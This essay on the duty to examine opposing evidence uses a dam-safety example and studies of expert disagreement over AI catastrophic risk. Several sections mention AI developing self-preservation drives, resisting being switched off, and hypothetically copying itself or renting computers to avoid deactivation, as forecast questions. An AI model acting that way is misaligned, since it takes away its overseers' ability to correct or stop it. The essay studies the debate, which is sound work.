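Journals and conferences already have reviewers examine other people's evidence. But a reviewer usually sees one paper at a time, and may belong to the author's camp or be hostile to it. In 1983 Warren and Marshall submitted their results on ulcers to a major Australian gastroenterology conference, which accepted 56 of the 67 submissions but rejected theirs. Šešelja recommends that editors invite members of rival camps to comment on each other's papers, and that conference organisers make sure information passes between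 the camps.

Someone who writes a survey article reads much more of the literature than a reviewer does. She can tell Anna how many studies there are and how many support each side. But she also decides what to include, so her readers need to know how she searched and what she left out.

A profession can also appoint a critic to make the best case against the prevailing view. This works even if no member believes the opposing case. But the critic is then arguing for one side, so he should also say how much of the work he checked.

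In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would show. Each side can stop the other from choosing only convenient evidence, and the participants come to know both sides' evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised one on the risks of AI. Such projects take a lot of time, and the people willing to join them may be less stubborn than the colleagues they represent.

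Whoever reads the evidence should form their own judgement before conferring with the other readers, since otherwise the whole group can adopt one confident person's mistake. Cocchiaro and Trpin describe the European Union's research funding programme, which usually has experts score each proposal individually before they meet to agree on a joint score. One member then writes a report explaining the decision. That report is internal, which may suit a funding body, but engineers who rely on others to read for them need to see the reasons.

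### What everyone else still owes

An engineer who accepts the job of reading the file has a strong duty to read it well, because the others are entitled to rely on her. They have less to do, but they can't just assume she has done the job.

At a minimum, each member of the group should know that someone examined the evidence and what they found. The history of ulcer research shows why this may not be enough. After 1954, a doctor could truthfully say that Palmer had tested the bacterial explanation in a large study and that the results counted against it. But Šešelja argues that researchers at the time already knew Palmer's method was unreliable. A doctor who relied on the study also needed to know whether anyone competent had challenged the method. Finding that out takes much less time than repeating the research.

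The other members must then let the finding affect what they believe. If the readers report that the construction file points to "unsafe", a colleague who stays at 0.8 because she hasn't read it herself has gained nothing from their work. The other members also need to notice when the report is out of date, as it would be if somebody drilled new boreholes next year.

Šešelja adds that scientists who see signs that their opponents may be reasoning well have a duty not to ignore them or publicly dismiss their work as futile, whether in talks, teaching or funding decisions. The signs she lists include how long the debate has lasted and how many experts have taken each side. An engineer can check these without reading the drill logs, although they don't show who is right. The engineer may stop tolerating the other side's work if she has good reason to think it futile, but the fact that none of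 her colleagues has read it isn't enough.

Sometimes a member asks who has examined the opposing evidence and finds that nobody has. She then can't infer anything about what the evidence contains from her colleagues' confidence, and she should press for somebody to read it. The best person to ask is whoever can do it well with the least trouble. In the dam case that is Anna, because she already knows the pressure readings and Ben is offering her the file.

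## What happened when the two sides of the AI risk dispute studied each other

Anna can learn a good deal about the dam by reading Ben's file. People who disagree about AI catastrophic risk (the chance that AI systems cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) have mostly arguments to exchange, because nobody has a file that shows what machines more capable than people would do. Researchers have surveyed how well AI experts know some of the ideas behind these arguments, and have paid people on both sides to spend two months examining each other's reasons.

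### How far apart the experts are

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both figures, along with a survey by the AI Impacts project, published in 2024, in which roughly 40 per cent of the machine-learning researchers who answered gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 per cent.

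Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both statements. Participants were also divided on more specific claims. About half expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 35 per cent thought that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly.

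In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought specialists together with *superforecasters*, generalists unusually skilled at predicting events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

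### Whether each side knows the other's case

One explanation is that the sceptics have never properly encountered the arguments. Field tested part of this by asking participants how well they knew various technical terms, including four from AI safety research. One of these was *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, a machine built to prove theorems and one built to run a factory could both do more with extra computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. If the hypothesis is right, a machine could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them.

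Only 21 per cent of participants knew this term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) The least concerned participants also tended to be the least familiar with such terms. Among those who knew about *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15 per cent thought that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises.

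The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The comparison for scalable oversight also relies on very few people, since about 25 participants knew the term well and 15 per cent of them is about four.

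Even a strong correlation would not show that learning about the arguments makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some of them make it their career. Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of Field's respondents, or at most about ten people, and most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, and everyone else's was about 3.3.

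This small group could have produced nearly the whole correlation. Suppose that the safety researchers averaged 3.5 on Field's scale from 0 to 4 for knowing about instrumental convergence, and everyone else averaged 1.15. These averages are guesses, but they fit the percentages he reports. The correlation due only to the difference between the two groups is the product of their shares of the sample and the gaps between their averages, divided by the spread of the answers to each question:

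0.093 × 0.907 × 2.35 × (−1.72) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.22

On these figures, familiarity and concern could be almost unrelated among the other 90 per cent of participants.

A better test is to give people something to read and see whether they change their minds. Field assigned each participant at random to one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, and each reading took less than five minutes. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a longer study of the arguments would do.

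Knowing a term is also different from knowing the evidence. Across the whole sample, 51 per cent agreed that advanced AIs would develop self-preservation drives, but only 37 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" even a little, so many participants must have agreed with little or no knowledge of the term. Some sceptics had specific objections to what they read. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from data points, when trends can level off. Safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar with technical ideas from mainstream machine learning. Field did not ask how well they knew the best arguments against their own view, so his survey can't show which side understands its opponents better.

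Still, a machine-learning researcher who dismisses the risk without knowing what instrumental convergence is has an obvious gap in her knowledge to fill. She is like Larry, the chemistry student who looked at the diagram and skipped the text beside it. She could learn the idea in an afternoon, and she would then know whether she disagrees with the argument or had just never considered it.

### Eight weeks on each other's arguments

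Critics of the 2022 tournament thought participants had spent too little time on each other's arguments, and that few of the experts could argue well for concern about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to address both criticisms with an adversarial collaboration between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved them. The organisers wanted people in both groups who would argue co-operatively, so neither group was a random sample of its side.

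The organisers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each talked by video with a member of the other group. Each pair had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might settle their dispute. The sceptics also read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on existential risk from AI. Most of them attended three sessions with specialists who worked on that risk. The concerned group had no equivalent course in scepticism, so the project was a more thorough test of what happens when sceptics study the case for concern than of what happens when concerned people study the case for scepticism.

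Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, another had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI taking power without one, and the last gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts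 and four lowered them, and the group's median rose but its average fell slightly. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who forecast over the same two months without talking to opponents, so nobody can tell how much the collaboration contributed.

People who held Elga's equal weight view and regarded each other as peers should have moved much further, but it is less clear where they should have ended up. The simple average of the starting medians, 25 and 0.10 per cent, is about 12.6 per cent, which is about half the concerned group's forecast. Averaging on a scale of odds, by taking the square root of the product of their odds, gives 1.8 per cent, less than a tenth of that forecast. Two peers at 0.8 and 0.2 would reach 0.5 by either method, but the choice matters a great deal when one side thinks an event is 250 times as likely as the other does.

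### Whether they understood each other

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the two sides changed their views so little. At the end of the project, the organisers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the answers matched fairly well. Sceptics said that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants gave much the same list when asked to make the sceptics' case. Sceptics could explain that progress in AI had been fast, that nobody knew how to make advanced systems reliably pursue human aims, and that competition might make developers careless.

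Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the misunderstanding explanation in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they didn't directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants volunteered that it hadn't. A person can also list an opponent's arguments correctly without having worked through the reasons for them. For example, a sceptic who writes that "alignment is hard" may not know which solutions researchers have tried and why those failed. A harder test would have been to ask each side to mark the other's summaries and answers to follow-up objections.

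But the results make it hard to say that either group had simply failed to hear the other. These sceptics had learned much more than the term "instrumental convergence", and several thought that machines might well behave as the hypothesis predicts. They denied that anyone had shown this to be likely, or that it would lead to extinction within the century.

### Where the disagreement was

Besides misunderstanding, the organisers considered three possible sources of the disagreement. The groups might disagree about what to expect in the next few years, what to expect in the long run, or matters much broader than AI.

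The long-run forecasts were closer in some respects than the headline figures suggest.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
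| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The very bad outcomes in the fourth row include extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being. The two groups differed mostly about when these might happen. The concerned group put nearly all the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole thousand years. Both expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and companies and governments might be slow to use what researchers had built. So anyone trying to persuade these sceptics by showing that AI was improving fast would mostly be telling them what they already believed.

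Some of the remaining disagreement came from how each side set up the problem. One concerned participant observed that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong before humanity dies out and multiply their probabilities. Concerned people tend to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and multiply those. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that extinction requires five steps, and that each has a 25 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then

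0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose instead that survival requires five safeguards to work, and that each has a 95 per cent chance if the earlier ones have held. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.23

Those results are close to the two groups' starting medians, and neither set of inputs looks extreme. But the two results can't both be right, so at least one list must be wrong. It might leave out other routes to disaster, or treat a failure that people could repair as fatal. Two people who reason in these ways each need to estimate the items on the other's list and find out why the two calculations disagree. They will learn little by comparing their final figures or adding items to their own lists.

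The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, since reality tends to be messier than theories predict, and they wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous. The concerned group thought that past cases were a poor guide to something so new. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to predict the extinction of a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to expect humans to live safely alongside something cleverer than themselves.

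### The search for a question that would settle it

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts about catastrophe. Most of the questions they chose to forecast would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened.

The question most likely to bring the groups closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The median concerned participant put the chance of such a finding at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 1 per cent. If there were such a finding, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe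 would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

This doesn't mean that the answer would be unimportant. Yael, the alias of a concerned participant in that pair, gave catastrophe a 22.9 per cent chance. She thought METR's finding had a 31.5 per cent chance, and would move to 30.5 per cent if it came and 19.4 per cent if it didn't. Her average forecast after learning the answer was therefore

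(0.315 × 30.5) + (0.685 × 19.4) ≈ 22.9

which is where she began, for the same reason that the unread file left Anna at 0.8. Her sceptical partner, Blake, would stay near 0.2 per cent whatever METR found, so by Yael's reckoning the expected gap between them would stay the same too. It shrinks only for someone who thinks that the finding is less likely than she does. The calculation used a probability of 22 per cent, between her figure and Blake's 15 per cent.

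A very low forecast also limits how much someone can expect it to change. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that evidence will raise her forecast to 1 per cent. She can expect little change and still revise her forecast a lot if something surprising happens.

Some cruxes would drive the groups further apart. One was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue human aims) would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 per cent. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts, and one saw no reason to follow people whose reasoning had been unconvincing before. Each side would treat a change of mind among its own experts as a sign that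 something important had happened, and the concerned group gave much less weight to superforecasters changing their minds than to alignment researchers doing so.

This distrust gives the participants more reason to study the evidence themselves, just as Anna would have more reason to if she doubted Ben's reading of the drill logs. The easiest alternative to examining alignment researchers' work is to rely on their conclusions, and a sceptic who ignores those conclusions has given up that option.

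Participants were also poor at predicting what would change their minds. Many in the concerned group had expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered those forecasts because of the political attention AI received that spring. The organisers also asked the group to estimate the chance of catastrophe if AI first caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The median answer was 37 per cent when participants thought about it for about ten minutes, but 17 per cent when they were asked again and given an hour. The second figure was below the group's original forecast. Some participants thought such disasters would frighten governments into acting. People who say they already know an opponent's evidence won't change their minds may therefore be wrong.

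### Checking the forecasts

Most of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030, but many events that haven't happened by then could still happen in time to matter before 2100. A positive answer may not settle much either. An AI system might avoid deactivation by renting computers from several companies and running a copy on each, or by breaking into a guarded data centre. The second is far harder, but it's unclear from METR's question which is required. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people who expect danger will tend to imagine an alarming version of the event, while people who don't will imagine one that meets the wording only on a technicality.

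In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, while the experts predicted 2030. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had reached the gold-medal standard. Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters' prediction was less accurate than the experts'.

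This is some reason not to rely on superforecasters to predict the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to doubt their forecasts about whether AI will kill everyone. The sceptics in the later project already expected very capable AI by 2100 and based their low forecasts mainly on what they thought would happen afterwards. The two groups in the tournament also often agreed about near-term developments while disagreeing about extinction. Most research on the accuracy of such forecasters covers questions that are resolved within two years, and nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technological change well over eight decades.

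### What little convergence means for a duty to look

Convergence is a poor measure of what the participants gained. Their views hardly changed after medians of 80 and 31 hours, but that doesn't show that reading your opponents is a waste of time.

The purpose of examining evidence is to be right, and two people can both become better informed without agreeing more. If the true chance of catastrophe were close to the sceptics' figure, they would have had no reason to change their estimate, and only the concerned group would have needed to correct theirs. Two sides can also converge on a mistake. Nobody can yet score the forecasts, so there is no way yet to tell from the project whether reading made them more or less accurate.

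These participants had also examined much of the relevant evidence before they began. The sceptics had already taken part in a tournament about the same risks, and the concerned participants worked on AI or had studied it closely. The collaboration therefore measured what further study adds for people who have heard the main arguments. Such study could have a much larger effect on someone like Field's typical respondent, who had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Because its participants were already well informed, the collaboration also supports a limit on the duty to examine opponents' evidence. Once you can state your opponents' best arguments in terms they would accept, and know which you reject and why, another fifty hours of the same debate may add little.

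Pharr thinks people who weigh shared evidence differently should argue about the weights, and the participants did so at length. When that fails to settle the matter, the next step is to look for new evidence on the cruxes. A sceptic who wants to see dangerous behaviour in real systems would do better to follow the results of safety tests than to read another theoretical essay.

Whether someone should read more also depends on what she has to decide. One sceptic said that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity and a 25 per cent chance should lead to the same policies, because both "easily cross the threshold" of what is acceptable. This is true for some policies. If a safety measure halved the risk of existential catastrophe, it would remove 0.06 percentage points of risk at the sceptics' final median of 0.12 per cent, and 10 points at the concerned group's 20 per cent.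 Both groups should support the measure if it does as much harm to society as a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it does as much harm as a 1 per cent chance, the concerned group should support it and the sceptics should oppose it. An official therefore has a strong reason to examine both cases before deciding whether to impose the more harmful measure, and much less reason to do so before imposing the less harmful one.

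### When the experts are divided and you are not one of them

Most people with a view on AI risk don't build AI systems or forecast professionally. Faced with experts who disagree this much, they could treat the disagreement as a reason for caution and more research, or set the experts aside and judge the arguments themselves.

The case for caution needs very little agreement with the people who are worried. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident that the median sceptic's figure is right and give the median concerned participant's figure the other 10 per cent. Your own estimate should be

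(0.9 × 0.12) + (0.1 × 20) ≈ 2.1

per cent, which is more than seventeen times the sceptics' figure. Most people would want to look into a 2 per cent chance that civilisation will end, and would want somebody to reduce it if they could.

A sceptic can fairly reply that, on this reasoning, any group could raise everyone's estimate of any disaster by announcing a high enough number, so the 10 per cent has to reflect some reason to trust the people behind it. The sceptics in the collaboration thought that long theoretical arguments about the future had a poor record and that confident stories about technological upheaval often came to nothing. They also expected people to respond to danger as it became visible, which a list of hazards can easily leave out. Caution also has drawbacks, and Field warns that undue alarm could lead to missed opportunities. These are reasons to hear the sceptics before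 deciding how cautious to be, even for someone who thinks they are probably wrong.

Judging the arguments yourself, rather than deciding whose numbers to trust, is tempting here because it is unclear who the experts are. Machine-learning researchers know how current systems work, but many of them know little about the main ideas of AI safety. Safety researchers know those ideas but may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have good records on questions about the next year or two. All of them risk going beyond their expertise when they judge the whole question, because it spans computer science, economics, politics and the study of forecasting itself. Tallying expert opinions only works once you have decided whose opinions to include, and that requires some judgement about the subject.

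But an outsider who judges the arguments alone is like Fantl's householder with the statistical argument. If she reads only one side, she may take her failure to refute it as proof. She will do better to read both sides' arguments together and look for the step where they disagree. In the collaboration, both sides expected very capable AI this century, so she can spend less time on that and more on whether such systems would acquire dangerous goals and whether people would stop them in time.

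Much of the work of finding that step is already done. The 22 participants together spent about 1,200 hours, if the medians are typical, and Rosenberg and colleagues set out the arguments each side gave for itself and the arguments its opponents gave on its behalf. Anyone can read these in an evening. Reading them won't tell her what the probability is, but if she finds she could have written only one side's arguments, she will know to study the other's.

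She should remember that even the two lists together are a selection. The organisers asked about catastrophe and chose people who disagreed about its probability. Some of Field's respondents thought the more serious danger was companies using AI unethically, or slow damage to society from misinformation, inequality and automated weapons. Those researchers fit neither group, so someone who examined only the sceptics' case and the concerned group's case would miss those researchers' evidence.

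## What follows if your opponents, or you, live in a bubble

Suppose Anna learns that Ben and the other engineers who think the dam is unsafe all trained under the same professor, eat lunch together and read the same newsletter. She may conclude that this is why they think so. A *bubble-based account* explains a group's belief by the narrow range of people and sources it hears from. Both sides of the AI risk dispute explain each other's views this way, and people who accept such an account often feel excused from reading what the other side has written.

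### Voices you don't hear and voices you don't trust

Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that people confuse two problems. An *epistemic bubble* leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone who gets all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics may hear about every new development in the New York art world but miss that his country is sliding into fascism. His friends can all be intelligent and reliable and still, as a group, leave out important news.

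In an *echo chamber*, members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. On Nguyen's definition, members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and people must share certain core beliefs to belong, including reasons for the distrust. He draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose attacks on the "mainstream media" gave his listeners a reason to discount whatever it reported.

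Exposure to outside evidence should help people in a bubble, since they have no prior reason to dismiss it. In an echo chamber it may do nothing or even backfire. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts control everyone outside the group and will make outsiders deny that the ghosts exist. When outsiders do deny it, the followers aren't troubled, because they expected the denial. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this *evidential preemption*. The followers may also trust their leader more because his prediction came true, although it should count for very little, since outsiders would deny the ghosts just as firmly if there were none. Something similar happened after an online forum decided that a pizza restaurant was the centre of a child-trafficking ring. When a member went there with a rifle, found no children and gave himself up, the forum concluded that he was a paid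 actor.

Nguyen thinks that people in a bubble are usually to blame for being in it. They have an epistemic duty to gather relevant evidence, and they are lazy if they could easily find it but never look beyond their usual sources. Falbo would deny that this duty is epistemic. Nguyen is more lenient towards a teenager whose family raised him in an echo chamber. The boy may investigate new sources energetically and still go wrong, because he judges them by the standards of trust he grew up with. To escape, he would have to suspend his beliefs about whom to trust, along with the other beliefs he had based on them, and start again by giving everyone a provisional hearing.

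People rarely have a reason to do anything so drastic. Nguyen gives the example of Derek Black, who did. Black's father was a neo-Nazi, and Black became a young star of white nationalist radio. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but a Jewish student called Matthew Stevenson invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black then spent years rebuilding his view of the world. A single case can't show how often this works, but it suggests that telling people in an echo chamber to read the other side may be useless until they trust somebody on that side.

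Ordinary disagreement is easy to mistake for an echo chamber. The sceptics and concerned participants who spent eight weeks on each other's arguments about AI were plainly not in bubbles by the end, yet their forecasts had hardly moved. People in echo chambers would have behaved this way, but so would people who had weighed the arguments and found them weak. The difference is whether they rejected an argument because of who made it or because of a specific fault, and most of the reasons they gave were specific faults.

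### Reading more than one partisan source

Someone who wants to leave a bubble may find that the other side's sources are as partisan as her own. Worsnip argues in *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources* (2019) that she should read them anyway. He thinks it is wrong to get your news only or overwhelmingly from outlets that share your politics.

His argument assumes that journalists of every political persuasion sometimes let their commitments influence what they believe and report, not that the truth lies in the middle. Every editor has to judge which stories matter most, but an editor who drops a story because it is awkward for her politics is biased, even if her politics are right. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, for example, left-leaning outlets gave great prominence to the fall of the pound. When the pound later recovered much of its value, Worsnip says, they mostly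 put the news in the business section, so their readers could have got a lopsided picture even if every report was accurate.

An evidentialist might say that you can read one side as long as you allow for its bias. Worsnip replies with an example adapted from the philosopher Roger White. You ask several economists at a party whether interest rates will rise, and they all say yes. Then you learn that the hosts asked every economist the same question at the door and shot those who didn't say yes. Their agreement is now almost no evidence that rates will rise. But you can correct for the selection only if you know about it. People who choose their own sources often don't notice that they are selecting for agreement, so they don't correct for it. They still seem to be at fault as thinkers, because they did the selecting. Worsnip concludes that one-sided reading is itself an epistemic failing.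 He adds that even people who suspect a bias can seldom tell how much they are missing.

Advising people to read only unbiased sources wouldn't help. A source that contradicts your beliefs will look wrong to you, so each side would follow the advice by reading its own papers. The philosopher Regina Rini accepts something close to this. She argues that it can be reasonable to trust people who share your politics more than you trust others, because by your own standards they are better judges of what matters. Worsnip answers that meeting your own standards isn't enough, since a racist's distrust of black speakers is reasonable by his standards too. He adds that someone with good values may still be a poor source on whether the climate is warming.

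Jennifer Lackey (2021) raises a different objection in *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology*. Critics often complain that Donald Trump gets his news only from Fox News and similar outlets. Lackey thinks the problem is that his source is unreliable. She doesn't think relying on a single source is a fault in itself. If she is right, someone who reads one excellent newspaper has no duty to read a second, and doing so might leave them worse informed.

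Worsnip accepts that you needn't read a source if you are justified in thinking it gets its facts wrong. But he sometimes reads the Fox News website and rarely finds anything plainly false there; he objects mainly to the opinions and to what it leaves out. Much of the dispute depends on whether an outlet counts as reliable if it prints only truths but omits inconvenient ones. If it doesn't, few outlets are fully reliable, and you can find out what yours omits only by comparing it with others. This argument is a good answer to Lackey, although it makes a second source valuable only for what it adds.

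How much hearing a second side adds can vary a great deal. Two advocates who each showed Anna one survey out of ten left her almost as ignorant as one advocate did. If the owner's advocate had handed over every favourable survey and his opponent every unfavourable one, she would have had all ten. Rival newspapers are useful to the extent that they resemble the second pair of advocates. Worsnip's duty needn't take more time, since he thinks an hour divided between two sides is better than an hour spent on one.

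### What a bubble-based account can establish

When several people agree, it matters how they came to be in the same group. Suppose five engineers each judge dams correctly seven times in ten, and make their mistakes independently. If Anna picks them at random and all five say "unsafe", their agreement favours "unsafe" by

(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69

to 1. If she picked them because they had already said "unsafe", their agreement tells her nothing, since she would have found five such engineers in any large profession. Nguyen makes the same point about a man who believes in the Paleo diet and then gathers a circle of advisers who believe in it too. Even if they all reached their view independently, he should discount their agreement about the diet and about anything that follows from it.

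Bubble-based accounts often go much further than this. Spelled out, Anna's reasoning about Ben's colleagues might run:

1. They believe that the dam is unsafe.
2. They hear almost entirely from people who believe the same.
3. So they would believe it whether or not it was true.
4. So their belief is no evidence that the dam is unsafe.
5. So she has no need to examine their evidence.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. A group can be narrow because it has excluded its critics or because it has already answered them. Geologists who study plate tectonics hear almost entirely from people who accept the theory, but they would probably notice if their instruments stopped showing that the continents move.

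If step 3 is true, step 4 is too. But Anna will seldom be certain of step 3. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that Ben would say "unsafe" whatever was in the construction file, and an even chance that he is the competent engineer she took him for. He would then say it with probability 0.63 if the dam is safe and 0.87 if it isn't, so her odds become

4 × 0.63/0.87 ≈ 2.9

and her credence 0.74. That is higher than the 0.58 she would reach if she trusted him fully, but still below the 0.8 she started with. Even if she were certain of the bubble, she could only go back to 0.8. An explanation of why Ben would say "unsafe" regardless can cancel his opinion, but it can't turn his opinion into evidence that the dam is safe.

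Step 5 would excuse Anna from looking, but it fails even if everything before it is true. When objectors paid Ben to say "unsafe" whatever he found, his opinion was worthless, but the file he mentioned was still worth reading. Anna can check whether an argument is valid without knowing who its author spends time with. She has to be more careful with facts she takes on trust. If Ben's colleagues drilled the boreholes, a wish to find cracks might have affected what they recorded and which logs they kept. Her suspicion is then a reason to look at how they collected the logs, or to have somebody drill again.

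Anna also has to show that steps 2 and 3 are true. She needs to know not only who Ben's friends are, but also what they have read, whether they have heard the case for the dam and what they say in reply. She also has to know that whatever they missed bears on the question, since everybody has left most things unread. Finding all this out would require much of the looking that the account was meant to save her. If she hasn't found it out, she is guessing, and Ben could make the same guess about her.

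The claim that people live in a bubble is most useful when it identifies a particular gap in their evidence. If Anna discovers that nobody in Ben's circle has seen last year's seismic survey, she can send it to them and see what they make of it.

### The AI safety community from outside

The AI safety community has attracted such accounts because many of its members share funders, online forums and moral beliefs. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace the community's central ideas partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do as much good as possible. They examine four ways people develop and spread those ideas: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. A UC Santa Cruz announcement (2025) of a talk by Ahmed describes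 the community-building and knowledge production as "mutually reinforcing".

If the same forum recruits people, advises them on careers and circulates the forecasts they later cite, a hundred members who expect disaster may count as far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. But Ahmed and colleagues studied this community closely and did not explore parallel ones in depth, so their work can't show that it is unusually closed. Most academic fields also have conferences, prizes and senior people who advise junior ones.

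Princeton's centre for information technology policy makes a stronger claim in its announcement of another of Ahmed's talks, calling an understanding of this culture "crucial to evaluating these claims", meaning the community's claims about AI. That is right about claims that rest on the community's authority, such as "most people who work on this are worried". It is much less plausible for a claim such as "this system copied itself to another computer during a test". Knowing who ran the test might make you check it more carefully, but you would evaluate the claim by examining the logs or repeating the test.

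Critics of the AI Impacts survey have mixed the two kinds of complaint. In the edition published in 2024, half of the 2,778 researchers who responded put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected bias because organisations that promote effective altruism had helped fund AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction from AI, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. You can't tell from the funding or her reply whether the figure fairly summarises what researchers believe.

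Other complaints were about the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. Some questions asked respondents to suppose that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Anyone can check these points by reading the questions and the list of conferences.

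The researchers who didn't answer also matter to the result. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven answered. The share of invited researchers who gave or would have given a figure of 5 per cent or more could be anywhere from about 7 per cent, if everyone who didn't answer would have given a lower figure, to about 93 per cent, if none of them would have. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but we can't estimate it from the survey without knowing something about the people who didn't answer. Dietterich didn't answer because of the questions, and Mitchell because she tends not to answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

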